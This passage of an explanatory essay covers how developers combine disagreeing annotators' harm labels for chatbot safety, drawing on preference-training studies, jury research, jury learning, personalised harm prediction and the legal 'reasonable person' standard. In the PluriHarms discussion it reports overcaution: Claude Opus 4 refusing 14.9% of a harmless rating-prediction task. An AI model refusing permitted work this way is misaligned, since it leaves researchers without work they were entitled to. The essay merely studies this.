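*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of the rules. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each answer. They combined the 1-to-5 toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small language models on each version, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

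| Method of combining ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that using the mean rating reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote did. They emphasise the 53% gain from keeping every rating, but that method also gives a model more training examples. The mean is a fairer comparison because, like majority vote, it produces one label per item.

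That result doesn't rule out majority votes on a plain safe-or-unsafe question. With three people and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Their "majority vote" must often have been one annotator's rating picked by chance, which would explain why those two rows are so close. A mean can use all three ratings even when they differ. Requiring full agreement did worst, probably because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the items, which left little data.

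The same team also tested whether the number of points on the scale matters, which the Texas researchers had not done. The reduction in toxicity was 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 when they were converted to three points, and 0.198 when they were converted to two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

The experiment shows that the choice of rule changes a model's behaviour, but not which rule is fairest to the people who disagreed. A rule could lower toxicity just by making every model overcautious, without combining people's views fairly.

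*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies a classifier instead of a chatbot. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on almost half the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

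Most of these disagreements don't seem to come from carelessness. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decision, and for 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words, so they had apparently noticed the same thing but judged it differently.

A model trained on the majority labels matched the majority on about 80% of posts where annotators had agreed and 58% of those where they hadn't. Much of this drop comes from scoring the model against the majority label, which a person picked at random from the panel would match only 67% of the time on a post with a 2–1 split. The model's confidence is more worrying, because it still averaged 0.71 when the model was wrong about posts on the line between hateful and offensive. Training on the share of votes for each label lowered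 that to 0.65 but did not significantly improve accuracy.

Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that reward models have the same problem, but they call this a hypothesis because they tested only one boundary in one dataset with one family of models.

### Jurors who talk before they decide

Jurors have to talk to each other, so one who knows something relevant can change the others' opinions, which votes and averages leave as they were. In the cleaning tip example, a chemist who explained the reaction might persuade four people who would otherwise have outvoted her.

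Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) measured this shift in over 500 six-person mock juries that judged punitive damages cases. On the punishment scale, high ratings rose after discussion and low ones fell. Dollar awards mostly went up, sometimes to or beyond the highest sum any member had wanted beforehand.

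Discussion raised the erratic dollar awards and made them less predictable, although the researchers had reason to hope it would steady them. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. This could happen once a jury has agreed that a company behaved badly, because anyone who proposes a smaller sum may appear to be defending the company.

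Criminal mock juries tend to shift the other way, toward acquittal. In 1988 the psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reported that jurors who favoured acquittal had more influence in discussion than equally large factions who favoured conviction. This advantage appeared when jurors had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, but not when they only had to decide which side was more likely to be right. Under the reasonable-doubt standard, one good doubt that the other side can't answer is enough to justify acquittal.

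Whether discussion makes people harsher or kinder seems to depend on the group's initial views, the scale it uses and which side has to prove its case. A guideline that tells annotators to mark an item unsafe when in doubt would probably favour the most worried annotator, while one that requires a clear breach of the rules would favour the least worried.

Because of the shift on the punishment scale, discussion can move two panels further apart even as the members of each come to agree, and this is hard to notice from inside a panel. Suppose two panels judge the same answer on a scale from 0 to 6, and their median ratings are 2.5 and 3.5. After discussion, everyone on the first panel might settle on 2 and everyone on the second on 4, which widens the gap from 1 point to 2.

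### Annotators who talk before they decide

Studies of annotators usually measure whether discussion raises agreement, and it usually does, though not always by much. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), three annotators labelled 50 sentences from reviews of scientific papers. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.55 to 0.63 after they discussed the disputed ones. The two who agreed best then labelled another 300 sentences, and the final test set contained only sentences on which everyone agreed. This makes the test set clean, but the third annotator's view has no weight in the later labels, whether that person was careless or saw toxicity differently.

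Annotators' labels can come to agree more without anyone being persuaded. *DeliChess* (2026) describes training annotators to label what each remark contributed in a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles. Their agreement with a reference set of labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3% after they saw the reference labels and revised their own. The paper rightly warns that the higher figure measures how they responded to the reference, not how well they agree independently.

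*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses discussion more selectively. The method first measures whether annotators are each unsure about an item or are sure but disagree. Unsure annotators get more context, such as the comment that a post was replying to. If annotators disagree, a new group discusses the item and writes a guideline for it. On the most disputed tenth of online comments, these guidelines reduced disagreement about toxicity by 11.2%. They reduced disagreement by 22.2% on a task where annotators judged how similar two words are, which suggests that disagreements about toxicity are harder to resolve through discussion.

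Extra context for every comment, by contrast, increased disagreement by 3.5%. People who know more about a quarrel can still take different sides.

A developer who copies this method should also have a fresh group rate the same items without any new guideline. Items with extreme disagreement tend to show less of it when rated again, because part of the first result was chance.

Some projects let one person settle disagreements that annotators can't resolve. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, two annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher chose the label when they still couldn't agree. A later stage used the majority label from three annotators, and the senior researcher handled the 4.2% of items on which all three differed. This is efficient, and a specialist in learning may well know best. But it lets one person decide the items on which people differ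 most, so the dataset should show which labels came from that person.

Finding out why people still disagree is also useful. The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, could see each other's choices and correct their own mistakes. The researchers then sorted a sample of the remaining disagreements by cause, such as an error or a difference in perspective. The work was slow, and seeing other people's choices can tempt an annotator to "correct" a sincere opinion. Asking annotators to give a reason for each change would make this easier to spot.

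*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a procedure that guards against several of these problems. Annotators first label each recording alone, and the researchers calculate the majority label. Each annotator then reviews that label privately and can object to it. Only the disputed recordings go to a group discussion, where the person who objected speaks first. The group can label a recording "Cannot say" if everyone agrees that it doesn't contain enough information, or "No consensus" if they still disagree.

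In the accent joke example, this procedure would let a lone annotator from the region explain what the other four had missed. It couldn't help the one-third of five-person panels that have nobody from the region. The developer should also keep the private labels, because comparing them with the final ones would show whether the group learned something or just followed its initial majority. If the panel still disagreed after the explanation, "No consensus" would describe the result better than "safe" or "harmful".

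## Should a model learn the disagreement instead of a single answer?

A developer can keep all 100 answers about the accent joke instead of settling on one label. It can then train a model to predict what share of people would call the joke harmful, here about 35%, or which people would.

To keep the answers, the developer only has to store each label with an anonymous code for its annotator. Xu and colleagues want developers to release preference data in this form. The makers of HelpSteer2, a public dataset, eventually did so after first publishing only average scores. Research that Xu and colleagues cite found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to annotators' errors.

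### From stored labels to predictions

The simplest method is to predict the distribution of labels. For a yes-or-no question, the model outputs p, the share of annotators it expects to call an item harmful. Training then minimises

loss = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

where q is the share who actually did. The loss is lowest when p equals q. For the joke, it is 0.65 at p = 0.35 and 1.62 at p = 0.01. If the developer had kept only the majority label, "safe", q would be 0 and training would push p towards 0, as if nobody had objected.

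q is usually estimated from a handful of people. If 35% of the public would object to a joke, 12% of five-person panels would include no one who objects. A model can still learn from such panels because these errors tend to cancel out over many similar items.

A predicted share doesn't show who objects, so other methods predict each annotator's labels separately. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) lists several. A developer can train one model per annotator, though each model then has little data. Another option is to train a single model with a separate output for each annotator. A third is to give each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to capture how that person labels. People who label alike end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's.

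Personalisation applies the same idea to the user. The developer collects some of the user's ratings and uses them to predict what that user would consider harmful.

### A jury of simulated annotators

The system in *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) judges comments by simulating juries of annotators. The developer of a filter for toxic comments describes who should fill the 12 seats, for example six women and six men. The system randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts how each would label a new comment, and takes a majority vote, or an average if the labels are scores. It does this for 100 juries with the same seats and uses the median verdict. A few odd jurors or bad predictions therefore have little influence, but an error that affects most jurors still affects the result. The system also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently.

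The model makes predictions much as a film recommender does, by combining embeddings for the comment, the annotator's social groups and the individual annotator. The group embeddings help when an annotator has labelled only a few comments, and the individual ones capture how an annotator differs from their groups. Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five annotators, and tested it on comments outside the training data.

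| What the model used | Average error for an individual's rating |
|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

The first model had to predict the same rating for everyone, so it was wrong about somebody whenever people disagreed. It was particularly wrong about Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. The full model's error was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators.

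The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The 16 moderators whose choices they could analyse gave non-White people a share of jury seats 2.9 times their share of the original dataset. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual. The juries also used a better model than the standard classifier, which explains some of the reversals. A comparison with simulated juries that had the same make-up as the dataset would have separated the effect of the model from that of the choice of jurors.

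The verdict on the accent joke can depend on how the jury seats are allocated. Suppose each juror from the region has a 75% chance of calling the joke harmful and every other juror has a 25% chance. If two of the 12 seats are reserved for people from the region, roughly their share of the original 100 annotators, only 5% of juries would have a majority for "harmful". With seven seats, just over half would, and the median verdict would change. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, which here is giving five more seats to people from the region.

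Fleisig and colleagues later removed the need to pick a jury for each text. One part of their system predicts which group a text may demean, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. They used the same comments as Gordon and colleagues, but described annotators by their demographics and their survey answers about online habits and experiences. This reduced the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69. The survey answers alone were as useful as the demographics alone, and asking people which websites they use is less intrusive than asking about their sexual orientation.

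### Descriptions of people and their past labels

In most recent studies, a person's own labels predict their next label better than a demographic description does. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would perceive a text. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on the individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin. This fits the earlier finding that random groups of annotators were as useful to a model as real social groups.

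Developers can also skip training and tell a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 models with about 43,000 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared whole distributions because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men rated a sweary Reddit comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The researchers used earth mover's distance, which is the average number of steps by which ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here the distance is one step. Ratings can differ by at most four steps, so the similarity score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

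Without a description of the annotator, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a description improved the predictions of most base models, which are trained only to continue text. In models trained further to follow instructions, it often made predictions worse for the groups described. For offensiveness ratings, telling these models that the annotator was Black lowered the similarity between their predictions and Black annotators' real ratings by 0.074.

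The models seem to have exaggerated or invented group differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator, but describing the annotator as Black raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's "distribution" for one text must often have come from one or two people. The direction of these average shifts is more reliable than any comparison on a single text.

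In their study of offensiveness, Wang and colleagues got better predictions when the model first reasoned about how a person's background might affect their reaction to the text. Given only a description of the person, the model usually predicted no difference between that person and the public. Even with reasoning, models without extra training were less than four percentage points better than chance at predicting which way a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular text. That margin is too small for a developer to rely on simulated annotators instead of recruiting real ones.

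### Predicting one person's view of harm

Li and colleagues directly tested personalised safety models using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 Americans each rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They gave models up to 100 of a person's ratings and had them predict that person's ratings of the other 50 prompts. For comparison, they also gave models everyone's average ratings or no ratings. The models included GPT-4.1, a general language model from OpenAI, and two specialised safety models, SafetyAnalyst and WildGuard.

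| Model | What it had to go on | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The person's past ratings | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | A written profile of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Everyone's average ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | No ratings | 26.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst | The person's past ratings | 31.1 |
| SafetyAnalyst | Everyone's average ratings | 36.1 |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | No ratings | 36.4 |
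| WildGuard, yes or no | No ratings | 40.3 |

Average ratings barely helped GPT-4.1, perhaps because it already had a fair idea of typical opinion. A person's own ratings reduced its error by nearly a quarter compared with the averages. GPT-4.1 also wrote the profiles of people's values from the same past ratings, but the profiles evidently lost some of the information. People don't need to rate 100 prompts for their ratings to help. With only 10 or 20 past ratings, choosing the ones most similar to the new prompt helped, but with 50 the choice made no difference.

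WildGuard's yes-or-no answers did slightly worse than random guesses, which had an error of 38.6 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WildGuard, which is built to decide whether a prompt is safe. Its answers can only count as 0 or 100, so they are far off whenever a person's rating is 50. Some general models refused to do the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the time, although Li and colleagues had only asked it to predict a rating.

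These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. It is unclear how much any model could improve, because part of the remaining error may come from people's own inconsistency. Some of the gain from personalisation may also come from learning how a person uses the scale. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding a fixed amount for each annotator made predictions of toxicity ratings far more accurate. Li and colleagues' comparison has no such baseline, so it can't distinguish people who see different harms from people who just give higher numbers.

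### Mistakes, vague rules and values

A model that predicts annotators well will also predict their mistakes, so a developer needs to know what caused a disagreement before training on it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes disagreements caused by misunderstandings or mistakes, ambiguous rules, and differences in values. Misunderstandings and mistakes call for better annotator training and checks, and ambiguous rules need to be clarified. Only differences in values give a developer a good reason to teach the model several answers.

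Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often give reasons that aren't the real ones. The researchers instead tried to infer each annotator's implicit policy from the labels alone. They had a language model list concepts that matter for safety, such as ammunition, and then marked which concepts appeared in each text. For each annotator, a simple model learned which concepts, alone or in combination, led to the label "unsafe", and treated all other texts as safe. The result is a short list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text makes a false factual claim and the chatbot changes the subject". Comparing two annotators' rules shows where their labels differ.

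Most of the validation used AI models as annotators. For five language models, the learned rules matched the annotator's label on 71–83% of new items but caught only 47–78% of the items the annotator had called unsafe. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but most of these results are lower. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers told one copy of an OpenAI model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method correctly recovered the difference from their labels.

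The researchers also had an AI model edit unsafe texts to remove whatever the rules had identified as the problem. In most cases, the annotator's new label matched the prediction. But the model sometimes just added a note that the text was fictional, so a changed label didn't always mean that the rules had found the real cause.

The researchers then applied the method to the human labels in DICES, comparing each annotator's rules with rules learned from the safety experts' labels. Some annotators had marked conversations unsafe because the user was offensive. The researchers classed this as a misunderstanding, since the task was to judge the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers classed this as ambiguity, because the policy didn't specify whether such replies were acceptable.

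Those classifications are plausible, but they come from the researchers' reading of the rules, not from the method. Someone who marks a whole conversation unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't be friendly to a bigot. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about, not why, and that ambiguity is often hard to separate from a difference in values. Their analysis also appears to include the 19 annotators whom the makers of DICES had dropped for careless work.

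A developer could test whether an unclear rule caused the disagreement by rewriting the rule and giving the same items to new annotators. If they still disagree, the old wording probably wasn't the main cause. If they agree with one another, they may still privately reject the new rule, so the developer should also ask whether they think it is right. Repeating some items would help to identify careless annotators.

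### A prediction is not a decision

The best argument for learning a distribution is that models otherwise tend to overestimate agreement. Wang and colleagues had models estimate what share of people would find each text offensive. Without information about the annotator, the models put the share below 10% for 37.1% of the texts, but the true share was that low for only 16.8%. Estimating the share directly was also more accurate than predicting individual yes-or-no answers and averaging them. A developer who only wants to know how divided people are may therefore not need to simulate each person.

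Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending texts to human moderators when their system predicts a wide spread of opinion. This is sensible, but a prediction that 50% of people would object can have two different causes. The model may predict an even split with high confidence, or it may give equal odds to everybody objecting and nobody objecting, perhaps because the text contains unfamiliar slang. Two annotators would agree half the time in the first case but always in the second, where a few labels would show whether people object. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a range for the percentage as well as a single estimate.

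Even a perfectly accurate distribution of annotators' votes doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. The accent joke and the tip for mixing cleaning products each got 35 votes out of 100 for "harmful". The chatbot can easily tell a different joke, but the developer should check the chemistry of the tip, because whether the fumes are dangerous doesn't depend on annotators' opinions. As Gordon and colleagues point out, a distribution is enough to act on only if the aim is always to satisfy the largest number of annotators.

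It would be worse to have the chatbot comply with each request in proportion to the share of annotators who see no harm in it. Suppose 5% of annotators see no harm in a request for instructions to make a poison. The chatbot would then answer one such request in 20, and somebody who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting the instructions.

The disagreement can still be useful in the answer. If a user asks whether the accent joke is suitable for a wedding speech, a chatbot can say that many people from the region would mind. A developer that must allow or block a text can also record the objections, so it knows which decisions to revisit when people complain.

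### Personal thresholds and other people's safety

Personalisation seems to avoid the problem, since each user could have their own limit. This works well for offence, because someone who enjoys crude jokes can have them and someone who finds them upsetting can avoid them, without the two having to agree.

But many of the PluriHarms prompts involve danger to others. One annotator gave a 0 to a question about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. An ideal personalised model would predict that rating, but the rating doesn't justify answering the question, because the answer could endanger people who live near the reactor. A user who wanted dangerous information could also rate everything as harmless until the model no longer limited its answers.

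A user's own ratings can also miss harms to that user. A person at risk of self-harm may rate a list of objects used for it as harmless, and their past ratings, perhaps from a better week, won't show that they are now in danger. A joke also stops being a private matter when the user posts it online. A developer could let users adjust the limits on swearing, crude humour and graphic description, but keep common limits for danger to other people and for serious danger to the user. It would still need a common judgment about where to set the common limits.

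### Who fills the seats

Jury learning has the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose the jurors. Unlike real jurors, Gordon and colleagues' simulated ones don't talk to each other, and one developer can choose them all. If the developer picks racist jurors, even unintentionally, the filter will be racist.

Still, a visible choice is better than one hidden in a majority vote. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try other combinations and object. They also warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. A moderator could tell an angry user that "the jury" removed a post that no juror had seen.

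Users of Fleisig and colleagues' system don't have to pick jurors, but its design assumes that the group a text targets should have a special say. The system also has to identify that group and find annotators who belong to it. The dataset that both teams used records race, gender, politics, education and several other traits, but not the region where people grew up, so neither system could use it to assemble a jury for the accent joke. A developer would first have to survey people from that region.

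## Would a "reasonable person" standard solve the problem?

Somebody has to choose the annotators, whether real or simulated, and that choice can decide the label. The "reasonable person" standard used in courts seems to avoid this problem. Jurors compare what someone did with what an imaginary reasonable person would have done in the same situation. If every annotator could imagine the same reasonable person, it would matter much less who the annotators were.

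### What the law uses the reasonable person for

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a spill on a grocery store's floor. If a customer slips, the store generally has to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, and no law sets a time limit for cleaning up. Reasonable care is a standard because jurors have to judge afterwards what the circumstances required, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, which lawmakers set in advance.

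*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "reasonable" through contract, criminal and injury law in several countries. The standard sometimes concerns a reaction instead of an action. In American privacy law, for example, a fact counts as private if a reasonable person would find its disclosure embarrassing. This use is closer to most safety labels, since an annotator usually judges how a text would affect people.

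The legal philosopher John Gardner thought the vagueness was deliberate. In his view, lawmakers who write "reasonable" leave the question to whoever decides the case, who can then weigh reasons that no rule could list. A developer who wrote "reasonable" into a labelling guideline would likewise leave the question to the annotators, so the labels would still depend on the annotators' own judgments of harm.

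### An average person, an ideal person or a mixture

Lawyers disagree about who the reasonable person is, but hardly anyone thinks it is simply the average person. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that nobody expects a court to treat a 17-year-old suspect as the statistically average American, whom he described as a married, working White woman of 35 with a high school degree. Common practice can also be careless. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal court held that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt new safety equipment.

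The opposite answer is that a reasonable person does what people ought to do. Economists have a precise version, known as the Hand formula. It is negligent to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an injury without it, and L the loss if the injury happens. If a $50 mat would prevent a 1% chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss is $100 and the store should buy the mat.

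Ordinary people don't seem to judge negligence by weighing a precaution's costs against its benefits. In an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, which Tobia and colleagues describe, 99 Americans judged whether defendants had been negligent. Some read that 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and others read that 10% would have. This changed their judgments, but information about whether the precaution was worth its cost had no effect. The instructions mentioned "ordinary care", which may have led people to judge by common practice, though real jury instructions often use similar words.

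Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether what people consider reasonable lies between the average and the ideal. For 13 quantities that matter in law, 217 people estimated the average amount, the ideal amount, a reasonable amount, or a "legally reasonable" amount.

| Quantity | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 17.13 | 9.57 | 6.92 |
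| Loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood | 29.94 | 13.15 | 10.48 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 12.80% | 18.47% | 22.17% |
| Hours taken to think over a risky business offer | 17.81 | 33.31 | 32.33 |

The legally reasonable amount fell between the other two for 11 of the 13 quantities, and the business offer was one of the exceptions. Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is partly about what people do and partly about what they should do. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026), Tobia still favours this reading over cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

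However, each participant answered only one version of the questions, so the results don't show that any individual mixes the two ideas. If about a quarter of people took "reasonable" to mean average and the rest took it to mean ideal, the group's mean for trial delays would also be about 9.6 weeks. Annotators who read the word in these two different ways would disagree with each other on a panel.

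Tobia and colleagues later put 33 such questions to 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of the countries, the legally reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, on at least 85% of the questions. In India this happened on only 30%, no more than chance would produce. Some participants there may have misunderstood the task, because other Indian answers were also odd, such as an "ideal" share of bullied pupils that was higher than the average share.

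Even if people everywhere mean the same thing by "reasonable", they can still disagree about what is reasonable. Someone who thinks crude jokes are common and mostly harmless will set a different limit from someone who thinks they are rare and cruel. A hybrid standard also changes with common practice. If most chatbots became ruder, the amount of rudeness that counts as reasonable would probably rise, even though it would hurt just as much.

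### A person who resembles the judge

Critics complain that the reasonable person usually resembles whoever applies the test. The legal scholar Mayo Moran wrote in 2003 that this person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge" (quoted in Arbel, 2025, *The Generative Reasonable Person*). Jewel (2019) describes the traditional reasonable man as a disciplinarian father and a judge.

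French law long measured conduct against that of a "good father of the family", an idea inherited from Rome. Lawmakers replaced the phrase with "reasonable" in 2014, but the amendment that proposed the change described the two ideas as in effect identical. That may have been meant to reassure lawyers, but it also suggests that a new name changes little if the same people go on applying the test.

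In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), an American appeals court held that Kerry Ellison's harassment claim should be judged by how a reasonable woman would see the behaviour, because the supposedly neutral reasonable person tends to reflect a male point of view. Ellison, who worked at a tax office in California, had received an anguished note and then a long letter from a colleague she hardly knew. A lower court had dismissed her claim as trivial, but the appeals court revived it. The judges accepted that women hold a wide range of views, but thought that many share a concern about sexual violence that men don't necessarily share.

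The Supreme Court never adopted the phrase "reasonable woman." In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), it asked whether a reasonable person would find a workplace hostile or abusive. In *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998), it specified a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances. This wording lets jurors consider a plaintiff's sex without assuming that all women think alike. That is appropriate because men's and women's judgments of harassment largely overlap.

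A developer could similarly ask annotators how a reasonable member of the targeted group would take a slur. But annotators outside the group would have to imagine the answer, and those in the group may disagree with each other.

People disagree about whether to tailor the standard to the defendant. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg invented 11 cases and asked 50 people which imaginary person was the right comparison for each defendant. On a scale from 0 to 100, support averaged 68 for a generic reasonable person and 55 for one who shared a demographic trait with the defendant. Opinion on demographic traits was sharply split, with many answers near 0 or 100. People were more willing to include a trait that seemed relevant to what had happened. In a case where a woman shot her abusive husband, for example, another group had judged her sex much more relevant than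 her age, race or job.

Kahan and colleagues object to courts calling people unreasonable. In the police chase case, the Supreme Court's majority in effect told a sizeable minority of Americans, many of whom share experiences and values, that only an unreasonable person could see the chase as they did. Kahan and colleagues call this "cognitive illiberalism", meaning a failure to notice that one's own view of the facts also depends on contested values.

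A quarter of the study's participants thought that ramming the car was unjustified. If the population resembles them, about 97% of randomly drawn 12-person juries would include at least one person who thought so (1 − 0.75¹²). A quarter of the public can be wrong, and courts need some way to end hopeless cases, but it is hard to call all those juries unreasonable.

The Court could instead have defended the result by arguing that juries would give inconsistent verdicts, that a ruling for the driver would make policing harder, or that elected lawmakers should decide when police may chase a car. Kahan and colleagues aren't fully convinced by any of these arguments, but prefer them because the Court could make them without calling anyone unreasonable. Similarly, a developer that decides to allow the accent joke that 35 of 100 annotators called harmful can publish its reasons without treating those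 35 labels as errors.

### Reasons that other people could accept

The standard's strength is that people who apply it properly have to give reasons, which a headcount doesn't require. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that reasonable terms are those that everyone could accept as free and equal persons. Under this test, a majority that enjoys seeing a minority humiliated would have to justify the humiliation to that minority, who have no reason to accept "we enjoy it" as a justification.

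The test can also count against the people who object. Suppose some annotators call the accent joke harmful because it portrays people from the region as stupid, while others think nobody should joke about the region at all. People elsewhere could accept a rule against portraying any region's people as stupid, since it would protect them too, but they could fairly reject a ban on every joke about one region. A vote count would not show this difference, because both groups label the joke harmful.

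Developers who want to use this test therefore need annotators' reasons as well as their labels. But someone still has to judge which reasons others could accept, and that person can mistake their own tastes for reason, as Kahan and colleagues think the justices did.

The test also may not produce a single answer. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, recounts an English case from 1864 about a contract for cotton arriving on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and the buyer and the seller had different ones in mind. The court found both readings reasonable and refused to enforce the contract. "Safe" and "harmful" might likewise both be reasonable labels for the accent joke. The standard would then exclude labels that nobody can justify, but the developer would still have to choose between the others.

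### Asking annotators about a reasonable person

The easiest way to apply the standard is to ask annotators whether a reasonable person would find an answer harmful, instead of whether they find it harmful themselves.

Annotators asked what a reasonable person would consider harmful may well give much the same response as when asked for their own view. Simpson, Alicke and colleagues ran three studies on how people judge others' harmful actions in *The reasonably prudent person, or me?* (2020). According to Arbel's summary, people relied more on how they would have behaved themselves than on the reasonable person standard. Alicke and Weigel's review of the field, *The Reasonable Person Standard* (2021), reaches the same conclusion, though Alicke worked on both papers. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), by Lawrence Solan and colleagues, describes a related problem. People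 tend to overestimate how many others read a contract as they do, so their own reading seems like the ordinary one.

People seem to imagine a reasonable person only in outline, so an annotator could easily fill in the gaps with their own opinions. Wu and colleagues asked one group which of a defendant's features a reasonable person would share, and another group which ones a reasonable person would not have. The first group chose 59% of the features and the second only 6%, which left about a third in neither set.

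However, projection explains only part of how people guess others' judgments. When the DIVE annotators guessed how harmful other people would find an image, the gap between Black and White annotators was about half as large as in their own ratings. If everyone imagined the same public and mixed some of their own view into the guess, their own view would make up about half of the answer. The two groups' guesses would still differ, but they would understate how much the groups themselves disagree.

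Guessing what others think is also different from judging what a reasonable person would think. To test what the "reasonable person" wording adds, a developer could give the same items to three randomly chosen groups. The first would give its own view, the second would estimate most people's view, and the third would judge what a reasonable person would find harmful. If the third group's labels matched the first's, the word "reasonable" would have added nothing. If they matched the second's, the developer would learn more by surveying the public.

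### Writing the standard out as rules

A developer can also decide in advance what is reasonable and write it down. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the technology company Cisco does this. Each category of harm has its own "constitution", a definition with required elements, decision steps, exclusions and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long.

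AI models help write these definitions and then apply them, in an extreme form of prescriptive labelling. If models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI system looks for the gap in the definition that caused the disagreement and drafts a correction, which a person can accept, change or reject.

A "reasonable person" standard can make AI models much more consistent. Berlin and Swanda had six models label real ChatGPT conversations, using either a one-paragraph definition or the full one. With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained attempted harassment in about 23 of every 1,000 cases. With the full definition, they disagreed in 0.4 of every 1,000. Other gains were smaller. Disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus about whether a conversation contained hate speech fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a drop within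 the margin of error.

Three models also agreed more often than three annotators did after reading the same definitions. For non-violent crime, the annotators failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38, a difference of only about two conversations in a sample of 392. A clearer form might have prevented the errors annotators made by choosing one category when several applied, such as filing a conversation under financial harm but not under crime.

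With consistent labels, customers can know what "harassment" means, and the company can relabel all its data in the same way after a policy change. But the labels no longer show that anyone disagreed. When Berlin and Swanda combined Cisco's existing documents, they found contradictions on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment. They debated these points and recorded a ruling, and the final labels reflect only that ruling, not the contradictions in the company's own documents.

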